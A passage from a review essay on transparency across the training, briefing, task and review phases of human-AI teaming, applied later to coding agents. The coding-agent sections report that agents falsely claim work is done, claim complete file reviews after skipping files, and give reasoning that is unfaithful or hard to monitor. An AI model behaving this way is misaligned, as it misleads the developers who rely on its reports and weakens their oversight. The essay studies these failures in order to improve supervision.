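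A store of plays is less suited to facts that don't belong to any one plan, such as a sensor that loses range in rain. MAD-HATR's inventory would include them, because it starts from everything the system can report. It also suits an existing system that wasn't designed around plays. A designer could use both, with the inventory to decide what people need to know and the shared plays to keep that information consistent. The REFLECT abstract has a wider scope, from quick tactical commands to long-range policy planning, and includes the automation's original design as one of the phases.

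### Earlier stages, and information for the agent

*Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, by Holder, Huang and colleagues, also begins well before training, following a system through conceptual design, detailed design, marketing and sales, training, operational use, and updates. It is a practitioners' overview with no experiment, but it identifies problems that would also affect a four-phase scheme. Software that gives no access to its reasoning can't provide explanations in a review, so developers have to decide on that access years earlier. A sales demonstration can lead future operators to expect too much. Trainers from the manufacturer often use data chosen to show the system at its best, and Holder and colleagues recommend using real data from the site where people will use the system.

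Holder and colleagues also want information to flow from people to the agent, whereas MAD-HATR's inventory covers only information flowing from the agent to people. Suppose the system proposes to jam a drone, and the operator refuses because she knows that the base's own engineers are flying it to inspect a roof. If she can only press "Reject", the system may propose the same thing two minutes later. If she can enter "friendly until 16:00", the system can stop proposing it, and reviewers can later see why she refused. Holder and colleagues say researchers still need to work out how people can best give such reasons in a form a machine can use. They suggest passing the reasons to developers and trainers too, since a person may have information that never reaches the agent's sensors.

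A designer could add this to the inventory by asking, for each item, what relevant information the operator might have that the agent lacks. Without that step, the four phases would help the operator understand the agent but wouldn't improve the agent's information about the situation.

### An experiment with six groups

Barber and colleagues propose to test the full cycle by dividing participants into six groups. The table shows which phases would include transparency information for each group.

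| Group | Training | Briefing | Task | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All phases | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All but training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All but briefing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| All but task | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| All but review | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| None | No | No | No | No |

Every group goes through all four phases, even where a phase contains no transparency information. The "all but review" group still holds a review, so if it does worse than the "all phases" group, the cause is the missing information, not the lack of a discussion after the mission. To keep the comparison fair, each phase should also last equally long for every group, perhaps with neutral material in place of the explanations.

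Training happens once, and the other three phases repeat over several missions. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 empirical studies of human-AI teams and still called for more research that follows teams over time, so this repetition would be valuable. It also lets researchers compare the "all phases" and "all but review" groups on the first mission, before their treatment differs at the first review. The two groups should do about equally well on that mission, and a large gap would suggest that one group happened to contain more able people.

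### When one phase can replace another

The difference between "all phases" and "none" estimates the effect of the whole package. Each of the other comparisons estimates the effect of removing one phase, which may be very different from the effect of using that phase alone.

Suppose operators take a quiz on when the system will jam a drone. Those who have never heard of the runway rule get 50 per cent right, and those who learned it in training or at a briefing get 80 per cent. Learning it twice doesn't raise the score further. Assume for simplicity that the other phases don't teach it.

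| Where people learn the runway rule | Quiz score |
|---|---|
| Training and briefing | 80% |
| Briefing only | 80% |
| Training only | 80% |
| Neither | 50% |

If an experimenter removes the rule from either training or the briefing alone, the score stays at 80 per cent. A designer might conclude that neither phase is worth keeping and cut both, and the score would then fall to 50 per cent. The six-group experiment could easily lead to this mistake, because no group lacks both training and briefing information while keeping the rest.

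Phases can also depend on each other. If operators can understand the log in the review only when their training explained it, removing either the training or the review loses the benefit of both. A designer who adds up the four losses will then count that joint benefit twice and overestimate the benefit of the whole package.

That sum is still worth calculating. If the phases work independently, the four losses should add up to the difference between "all phases" and "none". A smaller sum suggests that the phases can substitute for each other, and a larger one suggests that they depend on each other. But the calculation combines the random error of all six groups. With 64 people in each group, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a gap between the sum and that difference only if the gap were at least about 1.3 standard deviations.

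The design has a more serious gap as a test of Miller's proposal. He predicts that moving information out of the task will help, so the natural comparison is between people who receive it before and after the task and people who receive the same information on the screen during the task. The design includes the first group ("all but task") but not the second, so it could show that briefings and reviews help people who have a bare screen, but not that they work better than showing the information on the screen.

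A simpler experiment with four groups would fill this gap. One group would receive the explanations only on the screen during the task, one only before and after the task, one at both times, and one not at all. The first two groups would have to receive the same facts, and only facts that could be known in advance. This experiment wouldn't show whether training matters more than the review, but there is little point in comparing them until someone has shown that moving the information from the screen to before and after the task works.

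### How many people it would take

Researchers often plan studies to detect a difference of half a standard deviation (d = 0.5), which means the average member of one group scores higher than about 69 per cent of the other group. They need about 64 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

| Plan | Groups | People |
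|---|---|---|
| Screen crossed with before and after, 64 a group | 4 | 256 |
| The proposed experiment, 64 a group | 6 | 384 |
| The same, corrected for four comparisons with "all phases" | 6 | about 540 |
| The same as the second row, for a difference of d = 0.3 | 6 | about 1,050 |
| Every combination of phases, 64 a group | 16 | 1,024 |

Testing every combination would take fewer participants than the last row suggests. Four phases, each with or without transparency information, make 16 combinations, and each phase includes the information in eight of them. An experimenter can therefore estimate each phase's average effect by comparing half of all participants with the other half. With eight people in each group, or 128 in total, her estimates would be as precise as the six-group experiment's estimates of each loss with 384 people. She would need about 500 people to find out whether one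 phase adds half a standard deviation more when another is missing. She would also have to prepare 16 versions of the procedure, which may be why Barber and colleagues chose six.

Existing experiments are much smaller. Each phase of Srivastava and colleagues' Mars experiment had 90 people in six groups, or about 15 per group. Comparing two groups of 15 gives only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The researchers could combine groups, though, because they tested every level of information about the conditions with every level of engagement with the landing plan. Barber's six groups can't be combined to the same extent.

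Trained operators are scarce, so a full test of the cycle would probably use students or online volunteers in a simplified simulation. The cockpit experiment by Vogl's team, for example, had 24 Army aviators, who would make six groups of four. A test with students or volunteers would not show whether the results hold for people who do the job every day.

### Information that nobody can take away

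Barber and colleagues raise a problem with their own experiment. Much of the information that counts as transparency during a task is also needed to do the task. An operator who can't see the hostile drones, the system's progress or the actions it may take has no basis for a decision. If the "none" group lacked all this information, it would do badly, but that would show only that people need a working display.

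Their solution is to give everyone a basic level of task information and vary what people learn about the system's inner workings. In the example, all six groups would see that jamming is prohibited, but only some would learn which rule prohibits it, how the system scores its options, or why it has switched calculation methods.

This makes the comparison fair, but the experiment would test only when to explain how the system works, while Miller's argument also covers goals, plans and timings. Even if the "all phases" group did no better than the "none" group, agreeing a plan before the mission might still be worthwhile. Barber and colleagues also expect knowledge of the inner workings to help most in exceptional situations, when the system's task and usual behaviour don't explain what it is doing, so an experiment whose missions included no such situations could miss the benefit.

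The adjustable display could also shrink the difference between the "all phases" and "all but task" groups, because people in the "all phases" group may choose to see less information during the task. It would be safer to fix the amount of information in the first experiment and test the adjustable display separately.

### Measuring whether it worked

Barber and colleagues name common ground, trust, communication and reliance as the outcomes of interest but do not choose instruments to measure them. The table lists the main candidate instruments, applied to the base defence system.

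| Measure | How it might work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Situation-awareness probes | Freeze the simulation and ask what the system may do about a drone, why, and what it may do in 30 seconds | People may remember the screen without understanding it |
| Prediction quiz | Describe a new case and ask what the system will do | The cases must differ from those in the training |
| Similarity of mental models | Put the same questions to the person and the system | They may agree and both be wrong |
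| Anticipation ratio | Divide information offered by information requested | The designer can change it by programming the agent to send more |
| Appropriate reliance | Count how often people accept right proposals and reject wrong ones | The system must be wrong often enough |
| Trust questionnaire | Ask how much people trust the system | One rating can't show when they trust it |

A prediction quiz is probably the best test of what the phases are supposed to achieve. An experimenter can give it after training, after each briefing and after each review to see when people learned something. If some questions covered situations that nobody had discussed, the quiz would also test Miller's boldest claim. For example, it might ask what the system will do if two hostile drones cross the fence together and only one jammer is working.

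Similarity is harder to interpret. In the Mars experiment, the participant and the computer each judged whether to land the probe before seeing the other's answer, and Srivastava and colleagues used agreement between them as a measure of shared awareness. In the phase where the computer was right 60 per cent of the time, a participant who was always right would have agreed with it in only 60 per cent of cases, while one who made all the same mistakes as the computer would have agreed every time and been wrong in 40 per cent of cases. The second participant would still have scored higher on shared awareness.

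Asking operators separately what the system will recommend and whether it will be right avoids the problem, because an operator with a good mental model of a flawed system can predict its mistake and still reject it. Agreement about facts that the system always gets right, such as the position of the fence, does not cause this problem.

The anticipation ratio has a different weakness, which is that an agent that sends a message every ten seconds will have a high ratio even if nobody needs the messages. Counting what the operator offers and requests would be more informative. If she makes fewer requests, she may already know the answers or may have given up asking, and her score on the prediction quiz can help show which.

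The experiment would also need to measure workload throughout each mission. The list of outcomes omits workload, even though reducing it is Miller's main reason for moving information out of the task.

Trust questionnaires are the easiest instrument to use, but *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) warns that existing ones may not capture what is particular to these teams, because they were designed for human relationships or ordinary automation. Even a good questionnaire can't measure calibration unless somebody compares the answers with the agent's record. The comparison is simple when the answers are numbers. For example, an operator could estimate how many of ten proposals the agent would get right in clear weather and how many in rain, and the experimenter could check each estimate against the record.

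## Does the scheme work for agents built on language models?

Coding agents already supply information in all four phases of the scheme and can store notes between sessions, although nobody appears to have tested these features together. In a coding agent, a language model plans a job, edits files, runs commands and reads the results, sometimes for hours. The scheme fits such an agent better than it fits a drone, because the agent can ask questions and explain its plan in ordinary language. However, its explanations and reports are often wrong, so the user has to check more of what it tells her.

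Suppose a developer at the mountain rescue service wants the flight-log software to store times in UTC instead of local time. On the night the clocks went back, the old system recorded 1:30 for two moments an hour apart. The software has 60 files, and the database holds flight records from three winters. She gives the job to a coding agent and goes into a meeting.

| When | What the agent offers | In this job |
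|---|---|---|
| Training | System card, behaviour guidelines, practice on small jobs | She learns that such agents sometimes report unfinished work as done |
| Briefing | Clarifying questions and a plan to approve | It asks whether to convert the old logs too, then proposes five steps |
| Task | Progress notes and permission requests | "Step 3 of 5: converting old logs" |
| Review | A closing report with changes and test results | "All times now in UTC. All 48 tests passed." |
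| Between sessions | Stored notes | "Times are in UTC throughout" |

Her role resembles that of people who supervise other machines. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) studies experienced developers working with their own agents, using Thomas Sheridan's older account of supervisory control, in which a person plans, teaches, monitors, intervenes and learns.

### What she can learn beforehand

A system card is a company's report on its tests of a new model. Some cards describe the failures a developer most needs to know about. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models score false claims that a task is complete. According to one card, Claude Opus 5 can pass on unverified claims from subagents, the helpers it assigns parts of a job.

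Other figures are harder to use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The developer can't tell from this average which jobs to watch. Companies also publish guidelines on how their models should behave, which correspond to Lyons's intentional model, but she still has to find out how closely the agent follows them.

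People learn what an agent can do by experimenting with it. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft system that browses the web and writes code. In an hour-long study, eight of the 12 participants tested it with requests they weren't sure it could handle.

Practice teaches a developer less about an agent built on a language model than about one that follows fixed rules, because the same agent can do the same job differently the next time. Smyth and colleagues gave each model each review task 20 times. Opus 5 looked at every file in 39 of its 100 runs across five tasks. Since 39 is not a multiple of 20, on at least one task it must have looked at every file in some runs but not in others. If an agent does a job properly seven times in ten, a developer who tries it three times has about a one-in-three chance of seeing no failure. Companies also replace their models often, and an update can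 make the developer's old habits wrong, as with the drone's software.

### Can people judge a plan?

The briefing starts with the agent's questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches. Participants in the *Magentic-UI* study welcomed clarifying questions, and several wanted more of them when a request was vague. Two preferred to answer several questions at once, which they could do in a briefing.

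Judging the plan itself is harder. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people in four groups carried out six simulated everyday tasks with a language-model assistant. Some groups could edit the assistant's plan, and some could check and correct each action. The study used three tasks with sound plans and three with flawed ones. The table compares the group that could change nothing with the group that could change both the plan and the actions.

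| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan, no involvement | Correct result, no involvement | Correct result, full involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 52% |
| Alarm setting | Sound | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Flight booking | Sound | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% | 22% |

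People without any involvement trusted the flawed plans 86 per cent of the time on average and the sound ones 87 per cent, so they hardly distinguished between them. Being able to edit the plan did not help people distinguish them better. Involvement did not reliably improve the overall results either. Editing corrected a few of the currency exchanges, but it also introduced errors into some alarm settings that would have worked. People who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

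These figures somewhat exaggerate people's misjudgment of the plans. The credit card plan counted as flawed, yet it produced the right result 78 per cent of the time, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency plan is a clearer case of misjudgment, because it never worked and nearly nine in ten people trusted it. Plan approval also does not prevent errors in execution. The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but the assistant then usually picked an itinerary that did not match the request.

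The assistant used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is very old, and some of its failures came from a rigid format. The currency plan failed because it put two transactions in one step when the software could carry out only one action per step. A current agent would probably avoid that mistake. But its plans will probably sound even more plausible, so its remaining mistakes may be no easier to notice.

Joint planning looks better in a test with a simulated user. *Magentic-UI* reports that its system completed 30.3 per cent of 162 difficult questions and research tasks alone, and 51.9 per cent with the simulated user's help. This user was a second language model with access to a human-written solution plan, and it supplied the final answer in 18 per cent of tasks, when the system had none. The gain therefore shows that a knowledgeable helper is useful, but not how much of the improvement came from revising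 the plan beforehand.

The real participants mainly edited plans to add their own preferences. Adding preferences may be the most useful thing a developer can do at this stage, since she can't foresee every mistake in 60 files but does know that the service needs a backup before anything changes the database. She could also approve less at once. In *Cocoa* (Feng, August and colleagues, 2024), researchers and an agent alternate between planning and carrying out steps in a shared document. Similarly, the developer might first approve only the search for code that handles times, and plan the rest after seeing the results.

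### Permission requests that nobody reads

Claude Code originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files, unless the user chose otherwise. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By the time the agent asks to convert the old logs, the developer may have approved sixty harmless commands. If the agent has left out the backup, she should refuse this request, but it looks much like the others.

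Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests but reject 39 per cent of plans. Users could read every request carefully and still approve 97 per cent if only 3 per cent were bad. An experiment gives better evidence of whether they are reading. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on code and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

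Anthropic published these results in support of a product change, and the testers had no project of their own to protect. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have been those who clicked fastest. But even if developers were three times as careful with their own work, they would still approve more than half of such commands.

It makes sense, then, for agents to ask for approval less often. *Magentic-UI* sorts actions by whether they can be undone. It always asks before an irreversible action such as uploading a file, never asks before scrolling a page, and uses a language model to judge the cases in between. Participants in its study wanted to approve payments, but half saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart.

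Anthropic went further in August 2026 and made an automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. The check lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. The check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. A developer who had relied on the agent asking her first would need to know about this change before her next job. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Converting the rescue service's only copy of its logs would be one such change.

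### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Users seem to supervise differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's usage data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of its stretches of work, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions.

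Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but people who approve every action can also refuse one without interrupting, so the experienced users may not be correcting the agent any more often. The experienced group also probably leaves out people who disliked the agent and stopped using it long before their 750th session. People most often interrupted to correct the agent or add technical context (32 per cent), but the data do not show how many mistakes they missed.

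This pattern only partly supports the idea that experience reduces the need for information during the task. Experienced users do without many of the requests, but they can't interrupt at the right moment unless they know what the agent is doing. The developer could stop the conversion if she saw the progress note "Step 3 of 5" and realised that no backup had been made, but she could hardly do so from her meeting without an alert.

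In the *Magentic-UI* study, participants ran three tasks at once, and many said they would want to work this way. Some could easily tell what had happened when they came back to a task, because the system gave a summary. Others struggled to catch up. Three found the reasoning text too wordy.

Supervising delegated work also seems to take some mental effort. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, most thought coding agents had reduced their workload, but many still found supervision mentally demanding. Before giving agents more freedom, the developers wanted them to be reliable, stay within limits, make their actions visible, and let people undo those actions.

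### Can she believe the agent's reasoning?

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. These steps resemble the reasons at SAT level 2. For example, the agent might write that it is skipping the export screen because that file doesn't handle times. But a chain of thought can give a convincing reason that had little to do with the decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that this leads people to trust models more than they should.

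In a common test, researchers add a hint to a question and see whether the model mentions the hint when it affects the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models mentioned it less than 20 per cent of the time, though they are more faithful than models not trained to reason. Planted hints are artificial, so the figure may not apply to coding work. However, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes similar problems without hints. Some models answer yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. The paper also reports actions that a reader could not have predicted from the model's reasoning, which is a serious weakness if the reader relies on that reasoning to learn what the model will do next.

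The written reasoning can still be useful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that it tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. If the agent works out step by step which entries fall in the repeated hour, those steps probably affect the result. A one-line reason for skipping a file deserves less confidence, because the model could have made that choice without writing anything down.

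Even accurate reasoning may be incomplete. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research that separates faithfulness from monitorability, because a model can appear faithful while omitting key factors. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The developer can still use the reasoning to decide what to check. If the agent wrote that the export screen doesn't handle times, she can open the screen and see whether that's true.

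### Can she believe the closing report?

When she returns, she reads in the report that all times are now in UTC and all 48 tests passed. Both statements might be true, or the tests might have missed an error because none of them covers the export screen.

Such mistakes are common in real work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from developers' sessions with the records of what the agents had done. At least one claim was false or unsupported in 162 of the reports, or 37 per cent. Most individual claims were sound, though the error rates they give for their detection software imply that about one in five was unfaithful.

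They also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user's challenge. In 69 per cent of these, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing real work. One agent raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see every result, but the search page still requested only 100. Another passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent its changes to the wrong place. Dealing with a disputed claim took a median of three further messages from the user and about six minutes of recorded work by the agent, not counting the time users spent reading and thinking.

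Smyth and colleagues tested the narrower question of whether agents accurately report how much they have read. Twelve models reviewed collections of documents or code in which the researchers had planted defects. A file counted as read if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it.

| What happened | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read every file | 32% | 32% |
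| Skipped files and disclosed it | 13% | 77% |
| Skipped files without disclosing it | 19% | 42% |
| Skipped files but claimed a complete review | 36% | 58% |

When agents skipped files, their reports were misleading 80 per cent of the time. Agents missed the most defects in the runs where they reported honestly that their review was incomplete, but a developer who reads such a report knows she has to look further. If the agent falsely claims to have reviewed everything, she has a reason to stop looking.

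Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates don't apply to coding work in general. The 37 per cent from real sessions is a better guide to everyday reports, although it covers many other kinds of false claim. More capable models may not solve the problem. Within the Claude and GPT families, they were about as likely as weaker ones to mislead when they had skipped files. OpenAI had rewarded an earlier model for admitting failure on impossible tasks, but the GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 94 per cent of their incomplete runs.

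The drone operator's log may omit the check she needs to see, but the software around a coding agent can record every command and its output, separately from the agent's own account. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares an agent's report with this record. It caught 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 per cent of its alarms were correct. The same language model caught only 60 per cent when they simply asked it to find them. The detector can't show that the export screen works if nobody has tried it, so the developer still has to test some things herself.

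She can make this easier at the briefing by asking for evidence she can check quickly. For the flight logs, the report could list every file that handles times, mark which ones a test covers, and give the number of log entries before and after the conversion. She could then spot a missing file or a changed total without reading the whole record.

### Notes for the next session

An agent that resumes the work in a new session may know about the earlier one only from stored notes. These notes can serve as common ground, much like a list of what a drone operator has already learned, so the developer does not have to explain again why the logs use UTC. *Magentic-UI* can also turn a completed task into a saved plan, which the user can edit and reuse like one of Miller's plays. The study with 12 people was too short to test whether this helps.

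Notes also preserve mistakes. In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent added four items to a list of six and reported 14 pending items instead of ten. The wrong total also went into the project's notes. The user noticed the jump and the agent corrected the file; otherwise, the next session would have started from the wrong number.

A false note about the flight logs could do more damage. If the notes read "Times are in UTC throughout" but the export screen still uses local time, the next agent may build a search timeline from exported times that are an hour wrong in summer. The developer should therefore correct the notes during the review and mark which claims someone has checked and which the agent has only reported. A note such as "Database converted, totals match; export screen not tested" would show the next agent where to start.
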